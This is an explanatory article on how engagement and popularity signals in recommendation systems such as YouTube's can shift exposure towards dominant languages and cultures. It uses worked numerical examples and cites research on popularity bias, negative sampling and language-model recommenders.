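# How popularity and engagement signals can skew recommendations towards dominant languages and cultures

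## How do recommendation systems use engagement and popularity?

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service. Recommenders choose the videos on YouTube's home page, the next clip on TikTok and the rows of films on Netflix. Most rank items by predicting how a user will react, based on records of earlier reactions such as clicks, minutes watched, likes, shares and skips. These records are called engagement signals. Services combine them across many users into popularity metrics, such as views, subscriber numbers and average watch time.

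Far more people can produce such signals in some languages than in others. Hundreds of millions of people can follow a video in English or Hindi, while a little over two million can follow one in Slovenian. Researchers have therefore asked whether ranking by engagement shifts exposure (how often and how prominently a service shows an item) towards a market's dominant language, meaning the one with the larger reachable audience there, and towards the culture of large countries. The difference in audience size makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a page full of English videos could also reflect a catalogue full of English videos, or viewers who like them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing where popularity enters a recommender.

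In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why recommendation systems usually optimise for engagement. A company may want loyal users and advertising income, but it has no good way to measure what one recommendation adds to either. Engagement gives it immediate feedback on every item shown. Platforms define engagement differently. Facebook has used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, then moved to watch time after clickbait thumbnails had spread. Predictions of what any one person will engage with are weak. Narayanan noted that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Across millions of users, however, the predictions are accurate enough to steer a great deal of attention.

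### From upload to home page

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by YouTube's engineers, describes two neural networks working in sequence. The first, for candidate generation, cuts a catalogue of millions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit the user. The second, for ranking, scores these more carefully and puts them in order. YouTube split the work this way because a page has to load in a fraction of a second, and no detailed model could score the whole catalogue in that time. YouTube has since replaced parts of the 2016 system, though its engineers still speak of a retrieval stage and a ranking stage.

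Suppose a cyclist in Ljubljana uploads a YouTube video in Slovenian about repairing a bicycle brake. Before the video can appear on anyone's home page, the recommendation system must select it as a candidate. In 2016, that selection depended mostly on collaborative filtering, which suggests videos that viewers of a given video also watched. According to a company blog post, the system suggested the video maker Tyler Oakley to an executive's daughter because many viewers of another channel, Vlogbrothers, also watched him. The method relies on overlapping audiences and needs no description of what a video contains.

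Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, reported that recommendations accounted for about 60% of video clicks from the home page, and that suggestions based on joint viewing performed at 207% of the level of a plain "Most Viewed" list. But raw counts of joint viewing still favour popular videos. In an invented example, 1,000 people watched the brake video, of whom 300 also watched a worldwide pop hit and 80 also watched a Slovenian video on truing wheels. The pop hit has the larger overlap, but if 30% of all users have seen it, chance alone would produce those 300 viewers. If one user in a thousand has seen the wheel video, chance would produce only one viewer rather than 80. A recommender that divides by the expected overlap will pick the wheel video, while one that uses raw counts will pick the hit. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024),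 in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, described the same problem in shops' "frequently bought together" lists, where the pairs most often bought together usually involve very popular products.

The 2016 network applied the principle in a more flexible form. It represented each video $i$ by an embedding $v_i$, a list of numbers (256 of them in the published experiments), and each user in a given context by another embedding $u$ of the same length. The probability that user $U$ in context $C$ would watch video $i$ next was

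$$P(w_t=i\mid U,C)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot u}}$$

where $w_t$ stands for the watch at time $t$ and the sum runs over every video in a fixed vocabulary, one million in the experiments. Training adjusted the numbers so that videos which users really did watch next received higher probabilities. When someone opened the site, the system computed that person's $u$ and fetched the videos whose embeddings lay closest.

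Covington and colleagues built $u$ from the averaged embeddings of recently watched videos and recent search terms, up to 50 of each in the experiments, together with the user's geographic region, device, age, gender and login status. They trained on watches rather than likes or survey answers because watches were far more plentiful, especially for obscure videos. A completed video counted as a positive example. They drew the same number of training examples from each user so that a small group of very heavy viewers could not dominate the result.

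According to that work, viewers tend to enter a genre through its best-known artists and move on to smaller ones later, so the order of viewing matters. A model that predicted the next watch from earlier ones did much better than one that filled in a random gap in the viewing history.

When the brake video is first uploaded, it has no watches, so its embedding carries no information about who might like it. Engineers call this the cold start, and it affects new users too. For them, the 2016 system fell back on region, device and the other personal details. Narayanan likewise described language and geography as useful mainly when someone has just joined, before their behavioural record quickly outweighs them. Another common remedy is to show new users whatever is popular, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues counted among the legitimate uses of popularity. YouTube no longer does this for everyone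 on its home page. According to its help pages, people who have switched off their watch history and have no significant earlier history see a search bar and a menu, but no recommended videos.

Covington and colleagues made two adjustments to help YouTube recommend new videos. First, they trained the system on every YouTube watch, including views of videos embedded in other websites, because a system trained only on its own recommendations would rarely surface anything new. If members of a Slovenian cycling forum watch a video about brakes embedded in a post, the system can learn from those watches. Second, they gave the network the age of each training example. Without it, the output reflected a video's average appeal over a training window of several weeks, which favours older successful videos over new uploads.

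After ranking, platforms make final adjustments before showing the page. The top-scoring items would often all come from one favourite channel, so platforms spread the results across creators and topics. They also reserve some places for material they are unsure the user will like, to gather data on it, and they may push down posts they consider harmful.

### Ranking by expected watch time

YouTube's 2016 ranking network estimated how long a user would watch each candidate video if shown it. Its designers got this estimate from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, by weighting the training examples. An example in which the user saw a video but did not click counted once, and one in which the user clicked counted once for every second watched.

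*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out why the trick works. Let $N$ be the number of times that YouTube showed a video, $k$ the number of clicks, and $T_i$ the watch time after click $i$. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, $k/(N-k)$. With the new weights the odds become

$$\text{Odds}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{E(T)}{1-p}\approx E(T)(1+p)\approx E(T)$$

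where $p=k/N$ is the click-through rate and $E(T)=\sum_i T_i/N$ is the average watch time per showing, with a zero for everyone who ignored the video. The last two steps hold because $p$ is small, around 0.01. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and ten people click and watch for 300 seconds each, the true average is 3 seconds per showing and the weighted odds come to 3,000/990, or 3.03. The approximation worsens as clicks become common: at a click-through rate of 20% it overstates watch time by a quarter.

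This formula does not include a video's total audience. Suppose that, among people like a given Slovenian cyclist, 1% click on the brake video and watch for 300 seconds, while 2% click on a famous English-language repair video and watch for 100 seconds. The expected watch time is 3 seconds for the local video and 2 seconds for the famous one, so the local video ranks first, even if the other has fifty million views. But the system has to estimate these figures from other people's behaviour, and it has far more of that data for the famous video.

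The 2016 ranking network's inputs included the user's language and the video's language. It could learn to favour videos in the user's own language if the training data showed that this lengthened viewing, but its design did not require it to. Other inputs described the user's history with the channel, such as how many of its videos the user had already watched. The earlier candidate generation stage used location through its region feature.

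### What YouTube has disclosed since 2016

YouTube's public explanations now list satisfaction surveys, dislikes and "Not interested" clicks alongside watch history, and its *Recommendations* page adds a channel's reputation and quality. These explanations don't give the weight of each signal. The engineering papers are more specific and describe a change in how the system identifies a video.

In the older design, each video was identified by an arbitrary number with an embedding attached, and the embedding acquired meaning only as people watched the video. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind, reports that retrieval models using such identifiers work very well for popular content but suffer from popularity bias. Because they depend on accumulated statistics about which videos are watched together, they generalise poorly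 to new users and little-watched videos. Semantic IDs replace the arbitrary number with a short string of codes computed from the video's content. The first code marks a broad cluster, such as jazz music, and later codes narrow it down. A new video shares its first codes with older videos of the same kind, so the model can apply what it has already learned about them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have used it in ranking and improved their handling of cold starts.

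When Li and colleagues replaced the old video identifiers entirely in YouTube's home page ranking model, overall metrics stayed level in a live test. The click-through rates they used to track new videos rose slightly, by 0.59% over three hours, 0.85% over one day and 1.11% over seven days. They did not separate the results by language, so it is unclear whether a new video in Slovenian gained as much as a new video in English.

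*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method of candidate generation, in production at YouTube, that adapts a large language model to generate the Semantic IDs of videos a user may want next. Before fine-tuning, the model trains on equal parts video text (titles, descriptions, captions and channel names) and users' watch histories. Audience behaviour also shapes the Semantic IDs, because videos that people often watch together receive similar codes. The model is then fine-tuned to predict the videos that users clicked, with clicks sampled according to a hand-designed reward. The system can therefore find a new video about brakes on its first day through its captions, but how it treats the video afterwards still depends on what people watched.

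### The counter, the input and the prediction

"Popularity" can refer to several quantities in a recommendation system, and mixing them up causes much confusion about bias. The most familiar is the public view count under a video, which depends on how the platform defines a view. YouTube changed its definition in November 2026. *YouTube’s new ‘co-view’ count for TV estimates the number of people watching* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the count now includes an estimate of the additional people in front of a television. YouTube does not observe these people but infers them with a statistical model, which uses factors such as demographic patterns and viewing times and is calibrated against industry panels. If a million television sessions correspond to an estimated 1.3 million viewers, the counter shows 1.3 million, even though viewing behaviour has not changed. Watch time will also include the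 estimate, while click-through rate and average view duration will not change. *YouTube gonfle ses vues sur TV, mais pas les revenus des créateurs* (24matins, 2026) adds that the extra views bring creators no advertising income and do not help them qualify for YouTube's partner programme. The change does not apply to past views, so comparisons of view counts from before and after that month need to allow for it, as do comparisons between countries where families watch television together to different degrees.

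Popularity can also be an input to the model. Engineers may include a video's past click-through rate or recent viewing as one feature among many. In a leaflet on recommendations, YouTube describes similar "video performance signals", including whether viewers choose a recommended video and how long they watch, and separates them from signals about the individual's own activity. Such a feature may differ from the public view count because it may cover only the last few days, or only people who saw the video as a recommendation.

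The system orders the page using predictions made for each person. Narayanan put the underlying question this way: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Two people who open YouTube at the same moment therefore get different rankings. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, told creators in remarks reported by PPC Land in 2026 that the system assembles a ranking when a viewer arrives, rather than sending a video out to an audience when it goes live.

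Hiding the view counter, or deleting every popularity feature, would not stop audience size from influencing recommendations. The 2016 candidate generator has no view count in its formula, but its training examples were watches, and a video with a million watches supplied far more of them than a video with a thousand. A model that learns to predict the next watch will give widely watched videos high probabilities, because on average that prediction is correct. A large view count on a recommended video also does not prove that the count caused the recommendation, since a video that many similar people enjoyed will have both a high count and a high predicted score.

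### Popularity bias and the choice of a baseline

Researchers disagree about when a preference for popular items counts as bias. Under one definition based on over-representation, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues trace to Abdollahpouri and Mansoury, a recommender is biased if it shows popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Other researchers treat any emphasis on popular items as bias. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found both definitions hard to apply. If a system shows everyone the same ten hits, for example, it is unclear how often their popularity would have warranted showing them. They also objected that some items are popular for good reasons, such as quality, price or broad appeal, and that a newspaper's bestseller list does not obviously wrong anyone.

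A survey of 123 papers proposed that popularity bias exists only when the focus on popular items limits the value of the system or harms someone with a stake in it. That may be a viewer who discovers nothing new, a musician who never gets a hearing, or the platform, which uses its recommendations on things people would have found anyway. This definition fits the ordinary sense of "bias" better, but it is harder to satisfy because someone has to show the harm. Experiments with real users were very rare in the surveyed papers, and many papers assumed the harm. A strict reader could therefore say that most published measurements of popularity bias show only that popular items are over-represented. However, requiring evidence of harm can leave a real loss unrecorded because nobody has looked for it, which is most likely when the people affected are few and scattered.

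The same survey briefly discusses language. It suggests that a list of widely known films would probably show little variety in country of production or original language, and that less popular recommendations might show more, but it did not measure either effect. It also warns that recommending less popular items does not by itself make recommendations fairer, since some little-watched items have few viewers because few people like them.

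Both kinds of definition need something to compare with. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, chose the user's own taste. On their view a recommender may show hits to a person who likes hits, and bias begins when the recommended items are more popular than the ones that person usually picks. A common measure of this gap is the average popularity lift,

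$$\Delta AP=\frac{AP(r)-AP(u)}{AP(u)}$$

where $AP(r)$ is the average popularity of the recommended items and $AP(u)$ that of the items in the user's history. If a listener's songs average 10,000 plays and the recommended ones average 20,000, the lift is 1, or 100%. Lichtenberg and colleagues criticised the measure on two counts. It is lopsided: with the two figures exchanged it gives −0.5, so equal departures in opposite directions get unequal scores. And play counts have such long tails that one enormous hit can swamp the average, which may then never settle however much data one collects.

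Language raises the same problem of comparison, with more possible baselines. Suppose a woman does 90% of her viewing in Tamil, in a city where 60% of people speak Tamil, on a platform where 10% of the videos are in Tamil. If the service recommends her a list that is 40% Tamil, Tamil is under-represented by 50 percentage points compared with her viewing history and by 20 compared with the local population, but over-represented by 30 compared with the catalogue. The claim that "the recommendations are skewed against Tamil" is therefore neither true nor false until someone names the baseline. Which one to choose depends on whose interest is at stake. Her history is the right baseline if the complaint is that the service ignores her wishes, the catalogue if Tamil video makers say they get less than their share of exposure, and the population if residents want the city's public life to stay visible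 in its own language.

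## How can a larger audience turn into a higher rank?

A recommender can favour a dominant language without any rule about language, because it learns from what people watch and more people understand videos in that language. Suppose a town has 1,000 viewers, of whom 400 understand only language A, 500 understand both A and B, and 100 understand only B. The platform shows everybody three videos, one in A, one in B and one without words. Each viewer has a 10% chance of watching each video they understand and never watches one they don't.

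| Viewers | Number | Watch the A video | Watch the B video | Watch the wordless video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand only A | 400 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Understand A and B | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Understand only B | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

The A video gets 90 views and the B video gets 60, although the two are equally popular with people who understand them. If the platform also shows the A video to 10,000 A speakers abroad, 1,000 of them watch it and its total rises to 1,090, about 18 times the B video's, even though tastes in the town haven't changed.

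Ranking by watch rate instead of total watches reduces the effect of audience size. In the town, the A video gets 9 watches per 100 showings and the B video gets 6. Adding the foreign audience raises the A video's rate only to 9.9%, so the 10,000 people abroad have little effect on a ranking by rate. The ranking still reflects the local gap between 9% and 6%.

### What personalisation changes

If the system takes into account which languages each person understands, most of that gap disappears. People who understand only one of the two languages get the video in that language first, because their chance of watching the other is zero. For bilingual viewers the videos tie, each with a 10% chance of being watched.

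The system still relies on averages to rank videos for new users. It estimates a 9% chance that a newcomer will watch the A video and a 6% chance for the B video, so it puts A first for every newcomer, including the one in ten who understands only B. That is the right order for maximising watches. The region feature in YouTube's 2016 system would not improve it, since everyone lives in the same town, but the language setting on the newcomer's phone might.

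The bilingual tie matters because it covers half the town. If the system breaks the tie with a coin toss for each viewer, 650 people see the A video first and 350 see the B video first. If it always puts the A video first for bilingual viewers, those numbers become 900 and 100. By assumption, the bilingual viewers lose nothing either way, but the maker of the B video loses most of the available audience. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a small error in the system's estimates is enough to decide near-ties, which are common.

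### Scarce data

Such errors arise because the platform has to estimate watch rates from its records, and short records are unreliable. A video with a true rate of 10% will commonly get anything between 7 and 13 watches in its first 100 showings. A platform that ranked by these raw rates would fill its pages with obscure videos that had a lucky start. Statisticians therefore pull uncertain estimates towards an average, a method they call shrinkage:

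$$\text{estimate}=\frac{s\cdot m+\text{watches}}{s+\text{showings}}$$

Here $m$ is the average rate across videos, and $s$ sets how many showings that average counts as. If $m=5\%$ and $s=100$, a B video with 10 watches in 100 showings gets an estimate of 15/200, or 7.5%. An A video with 1,000 watches in 10,000 showings gets 1,005/10,100, or 9.95%. Both have a true rate of 10% among bilingual viewers, but the A video ranks first.

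Shrinkage favours well-known videos only among those that do better than average. If both videos had a below-average true rate of 2%, the obscure one would get an estimate of 3.5% and the famous one 2.03%, so the obscure one would rank higher. But the top of a page goes to above-average videos, where a long record helps. The gap closes as data arrive. The B video's estimate reaches 9.5% after 900 showings, provided the system keeps showing it.

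Calculating a separate average for each language could make matters worse, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose past showings to the whole town gave averages of 9% for A and 6% for B. If a new video in each language were watched 10 times in 100 showings to bilingual viewers, the estimates would be 9.5% for the A video and 8% for the B video. B's estimate is lower because earlier B videos were also shown to people who could not understand them, which has no bearing on what a bilingual viewer will do.

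Large neural recommenders rarely contain this formula, but penalties on large parameters during training have a similar effect, keeping a video's embedding close to its starting point when the video has few examples. In *Monitoring the Evolution of Behavioural Embeddings in Social Media Recommendation*, Saket, Jeunen and Kalim (2023) measured how much data an embedding needs at ShareChat, an Indian short-video app with over 180 million users. They took Hindi videos that eventually passed 100,000 views and compared each video's embedding at earlier stages with its final form. When the system updated embeddings in batches every six hours, a video needed about 10,000 views to come within a chosen distance of its final embedding. When the system updated them after every interaction, a video needed only about 2,000 views, and videos with fewer than 5,000 views also had better click rates.

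Saket and colleagues acknowledged that the distance was somewhat arbitrary. By a second measure, further views stopped mattering at 3,500 and 1,500 views. They did not compare languages. Still, if one in ten people who understand a video watches it when it is shown to them, meeting a requirement of 2,000 views takes 20,000 showings to such people. In the invented market, the A video gets about halfway there with its foreign audience, while the B video has only 600 potential viewers.

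### Popularity inside the embeddings

Matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, gives each user $u$ and each item $i$ an embedding and scores the pair by their dot product. Many versions add a constant for each user and item:

$$\hat y_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+e_u\cdot e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_u$ is the user's general level of activity, and the item bias $b_i$ is the amount by which an item exceeds the average regardless of who is watching. In the town, a model that learns from watches and non-watches would give the A video an item bias 3 percentage points higher than the B video's. To restore the tie for a bilingual viewer, the dot product has to add 3 points more for B than for A. When the viewer's history is short, the penalty on large embeddings may limit it to half of that, which leaves A ahead by 1.5 points. For a new user the dot product is close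 to zero, so the item biases alone determine the order of the page. Star ratings would not produce this gap, because only people who understood a video are likely to have rated it.

Even without item biases, audience size can affect an item's rank through the length of its embedding. A dot product equals the length of the user's embedding times the length of the item's embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. The user's length is the same for every candidate, so one person's ranking depends only on each item's length and angle, as *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) points out. An item of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 scores above an item of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, even though the shorter one points closer to the direction of the user's taste.

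Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, worked out why popular items grow long. They studied Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a common training method that takes one item a user chose and one the user did not, then adjusts the embeddings so that the chosen item scores higher. Each choice pulls the item's embedding towards that user's, so the expected change is

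$$\mathbb E[\Delta e_i]\propto\sum_{u\in U_i}e_u=\text{Pop}(i)\cdot\bar e_{U_i}$$

where $U_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$, $\text{Pop}(i)$ is their number and $\bar e_{U_i}$ is their average embedding. An item with a large audience gets a stronger pull. Its average viewer also resembles the average user of the whole service, so popular items all move in roughly the same direction.

To apply the formula to the town, suppose the embeddings of A-only, bilingual and B-only viewers are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and that the videos start at zero. After one round of pulls, the A video is at (90, 50), from 40 A-only and 50 bilingual watches, and the B video is at (50, 60). B-only viewers correctly get the B video first, by 60 to 50. But bilingual viewers, who like both equally, get the A video first, by 140 to 110. Including the foreign audience moves the A video to (1,090, 50) and widens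 its lead among bilingual viewers to 1,140 against 110. Removing the effect of length from the local scores would not produce a tie for bilingual viewers either, because the B video would be slightly ahead, with a cosine of 0.996 against 0.96 for the A video.

Real training limits this growth because items are also pushed down when they serve as the unchosen example, and the pull weakens once the model ranks a pair correctly, but some of the growth remains. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, an item's position along the "popularity direction" had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. They had defined that direction as running from the least popular items to the most popular, which guarantees some correlation but not such a close fit across the catalogue. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) reports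 a positive correlation between length and popularity for every dataset and training objective it covers. In *Adap-τ* (2023), lengths in ordinary matrix factorisation were still growing after 500 passes through the data, while the quality of recommendations fell.

At ShareChat, embeddings updated in batches were up to five times longer for videos with many impressions than for those with few. Updating after every interaction largely avoided this, so an engineering choice unrelated to content or language can change how much popularity affects recommendations. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) found a popularity direction inside newer models that predict the next item in a sequence, and used it to adjust recommendations to each person's preference for popular items.

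A model can also exaggerate the imbalance in its data. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to split the table of predicted scores for every user and item into layers. Each layer combines one pattern across users with one pattern across items. In three kinds of model and on three datasets, the strongest layer's item pattern matched item popularity almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. The weaker layers hold more specific tastes, but short embeddings leave little room for them. Training also strengthens the strongest layer first and often ends before the others catch up.

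Lin and colleagues tested matrix factorisation on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions but filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots, and the top 0.6% filled more than 63%. The study did not examine languages, but a taste for videos in a small language would probably be one of the weaker patterns in the data, because few viewing records reflect it.

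### The choice of negative examples

To learn what people want, a recommender also needs examples of what they passed over. Comparing each watched video with millions of unwatched ones would take too long, so engineers draw a small sample, known as negatives. Let $Q(i)$ be the probability of drawing item $i$. Given ample data, a model that learns to pick the watched item out of such a sample arrives at scores of the form

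$$f(u,i)=\log P(i\mid u)-\log Q(i)+c_u$$

where $P(i\mid u)$ is the probability that the user's next watch is $i$, and $c_u$ is the same for all items. If every item has the same chance of selection, the scores follow what the person is likely to watch.

Many companies save computing time by using the videos that other people in the same training batch watched as negatives. Widely watched videos therefore appear as negatives more often. In the invented market, the A video would appear 1,090 times for every 60 appearances of the B video. This lowers A's score by $\log(1{,}090/60)$, or 2.9, relative to B's, so the bilingual tie breaks in favour of the smaller language.

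Engineers usually regard this as an error and undo it. According to Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, a paper from the Russian company Yandex, Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou all use a remedy that subtracts $\log Q$ from the scores during training. For a user $u$ who chose item $p$, with sampled negatives $d_1,\dots,d_n$, the model minimises

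$$-\log\frac{e^{f(u,p)}}{e^{f(u,p)-\log Q(p)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{f(u,d_i)-\log Q(d_i)}}$$

Khrylchenko and colleagues noticed that the standard correction treats the chosen item as if it were randomly sampled too, although it is always present. Their version removes that item from the denominator and gives less weight to examples the model already predicts with confidence. They tested it on a music service with more than 300 billion interactions and measured how much of the next day's listening appeared among 1,000 candidates. The figure was 31.3% without a correction, 43.1% with the standard one and 46.2% with theirs.

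Penalising popular tracks too heavily caused this large loss of accuracy, which gives platforms a good reason to let audience size influence rankings again. In the town, the correction would restore the bilingual tie and would not in itself favour A. But the test averaged over all tracks, and its catalogue consisted of the two million most popular ones plus whatever people played that day, so it gives little information about how obscure music fared.

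Prakash, Bermperidis and Chennu (2024), working at Apple, separated their results by popularity in *Evaluating Performance and Bias of Negative Sampling in Large-Scale Sequential Recommendation Models*. They trained the same model with six ways of choosing negatives and measured how often its top ten recommendations included the next item a person chose. The table gives the percentages for three of the methods, averaged over 20 runs. The "head" is the most popular 2% to 6% of items, and the "tail" is the least popular 73% to 91%.

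| Dataset | Negatives | All items | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | Random | 1.44 | 4.41 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| | By popularity | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| | From the batch | 1.37 | 2.80 | 2.11 | 0.34 |
| MovieLens 10M | Random | 1.04 | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| | By popularity | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| | From the batch | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| RetailRocket | Random | 3.58 | 11.35 | 3.14 | 0.47 |
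| | By popularity | 2.02 | 4.17 | 3.19 | 0.45 |
| | From the batch | 4.09 | 11.82 | 3.47 | 1.10 |

On the first two datasets, random negatives gave the best overall accuracy of the three methods, but they were far more accurate than the others for people who chose popular items. Prakash and colleagues concluded that random sampling reinforces popularity bias. On RetailRocket, a set of online shopping records, negatives from the batch gave better accuracy than random ones in every popularity band, so improving accuracy for obscure items does not always reduce it for popular ones.

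### What bilingual viewers watch next

When a system suggests videos based on which ones the same people watch, only bilingual people can link videos in different languages. Suppose the town has several videos in each language, and that watching one doesn't change the chance of watching another. Two B videos then share $600\times0.1\times0.1=6$ viewers. Two A videos share 9, or 109 if we include the audience abroad. An A video and a B video share only 5, all of them bilingual.

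When the recommendations next to a B video are ranked by shared viewers, other B videos lead A videos by just 6 to 5. An A video that appeals slightly more, with a watch probability above 12% instead of 10%, would overtake them. Next to an A video, a B video would need a watch probability above 18% to rank first if only local viewers counted. With the foreign audience included, it could never rank first, because only 50 bilingual people watched the A video. The B video can therefore share at most 50 viewers with it, while other A videos share 109. As a result, recommendations can easily lead viewers from B videos to A videos but seldom the other way.

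Dividing the number of shared viewers by the number expected by chance, as with the Slovenian brake video, removes most of this asymmetry. If $n_{ij}$ people watched both videos, $n_i$ and $n_j$ watched each, and the platform has $N$ users, the ratio of actual to expected overlap is $n_{ij}N/(n_in_j)$. With all 11,000 viewers included, the ratio is nearly equal for two A videos (1.01) and for an A video and a B video (0.84). For two B videos it is 18.3, so on the pages of videos in B, the smaller language, other B videos now score much higher than A videos. All these figures assume that bilingual people like both languages equally. If they prefer to watch A, counts of joint viewing will reflect that preference too.

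The closest field evidence comes from shopping. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a large test at a North American retailer in which recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, and total sales became less diverse. Similarly, a video maker working in a small language could gain viewers from recommendations and still end up with a smaller share of all viewing.

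### New uploads and the channel's record

A new upload has no showings, so the shrinkage formula gives it the value $m$. If the platform takes $m$ from the channel's earlier videos, an A channel in the town starts at 9% and a B channel at 6%. With $s=100$, this 3-point gap shrinks to 1.5 percentage points after 100 showings to bilingual viewers and to 0.3 points after 900. A viewer's own history with a channel, which YouTube's 2016 ranking network used, can help the channel regardless of the size of its audience elsewhere. Someone who has watched ten videos from a B channel improves its chances on their own page.

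A new upload can also rank higher because its content resembles that of popular items. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, tested systems trained to imitate a collaborative filter by generating an embedding for a new item from its text and images. On Amazon electronics data with 12,601 new items, one system gave 27.6% of all top-20 places to 50 items, while 1,326 items appeared in nobody's top 20. The favoured items tended to resemble existing bestsellers, but many interested only a handful of people.

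A simple baseline in the same test matched new items to each user's history by content alone. It spread its recommendations much more evenly, scoring 0.43 against 0.15 on an index of equality, with similar accuracy. This suggests that the imbalance came from copying the collaborative filter rather than from the content descriptions. Meehan and Pauwels did not test channels or languages, but a system can detect the language of a description from its text. If it associates English descriptions with large audiences, it could make the same mistake with a new English video.

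What a platform recommends also affects whether attention concentrates on channels or on single items. Elahi, Khosh Kholgh and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Recommender Systems on User-based and Item-based Popularity Bias*, ran several algorithms on 126 million reactions to Twitter posts. Recommending accounts concentrated attention on fewer accounts than in the original data, while recommending individual posts spread it over more posts. The pattern was the same in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. The finding contradicts the common assumption that recommenders always make popular things more popular, but because the study analysed each language separately, it can't show whether attention moved from one language to another.

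### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films without any viewing records. Given a request, and perhaps a list of films the person has enjoyed, it produces titles based on the text in its training data. The number of times a film appears in that text may then have the same effect as a view count. Widely spoken languages usually have more writing about their films as well as more viewers, so their films could keep their advantage when a language model makes the recommendations.

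In early tests it was smaller than expected. In 2024, Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI the viewing histories of MovieLens users and asked for ten films each. They measured bias with a difference of logarithms,

$$\Delta M=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{a\in R}\log\phi(a)-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{a\in H}\log\phi(a)$$

where $R$ is the set of recommended films, $H$ is the user's history and $\phi(a)$ is the number of ratings that film $a$ has received. Claude 2.1 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.39, compared with 0.63 and 0.96 for two collaborative filters. In natural logarithms, 0.38 means that a typical recommended film had about 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history, and 0.96 means 2.6 times as many. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, so not every language model did better than the filters. All four were far less accurate: the best had a top-ten hit rate of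 8%, against 41% for the better filter. These models are now several generations old. Instructions to avoid blockbusters pushed their bias scores below zero, at a further cost in accuracy.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) examined the link with training text directly in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then asked the models which of two items was more popular. The resulting rankings had a correlation with frequency in the text of 0.795 for the larger model and 0.737 for the smaller one.

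Mozafari and colleagues selected only very rare and very frequent names, which raises the overall correlation. The larger model's correlation was 0.31 among the rare names alone and 0.51 among the frequent ones. Frequency in the text also correlated at 0.755 with views of the matching Wikipedia pages, so the influence of the training data is hard to separate from that of real fame. The models also judged popularity and did not make recommendations. A model may recognise a film as famous and still suggest a lesser-known one that suits the person better.

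*LLM Biases* (2026) explains mathematically how a small difference in frequency could grow. Language models weigh earlier items in a sequence using a method called attention, which turns scores into weights by taking exponentials. An item that scores 1 point higher than another therefore gets 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 7.4 times the weight. If frequent items gain a slight advantage early in training, attention can multiply it. The analysis relies on a simplified training objective, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how much of the bias in a working product comes from it.

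In recommendation tests, the gap has been moderate. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) divides Amazon products into those mentioned more often than average and those mentioned less often. The less popular group made up 44.5% of the models' wrong predictions and 38.6% of their right ones. The ratio of wrong to right predictions was therefore about 28% higher for less popular products than for more popular ones.

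Other tests have looked at which countries recommended films and musicians come from. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, gave Google's Gemma 3 a list of 500 highly rated films, with titles in English, and asked it to choose 20 for an unknown user. Most of the films it chose were Western. The list itself probably contained many Western films, so this result may overstate the model's own preference. But the list was the same for every user, and the films chosen for the unknown user resembled those chosen for users described as Western, so the model was in effect treating "Western" as the default. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, used no catalogue. The study asked ChatGPT and Mixtral for "Top 100" lists of musicians and for ratings of countries' musical cultures, and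 found a strong preference for Western music in both.

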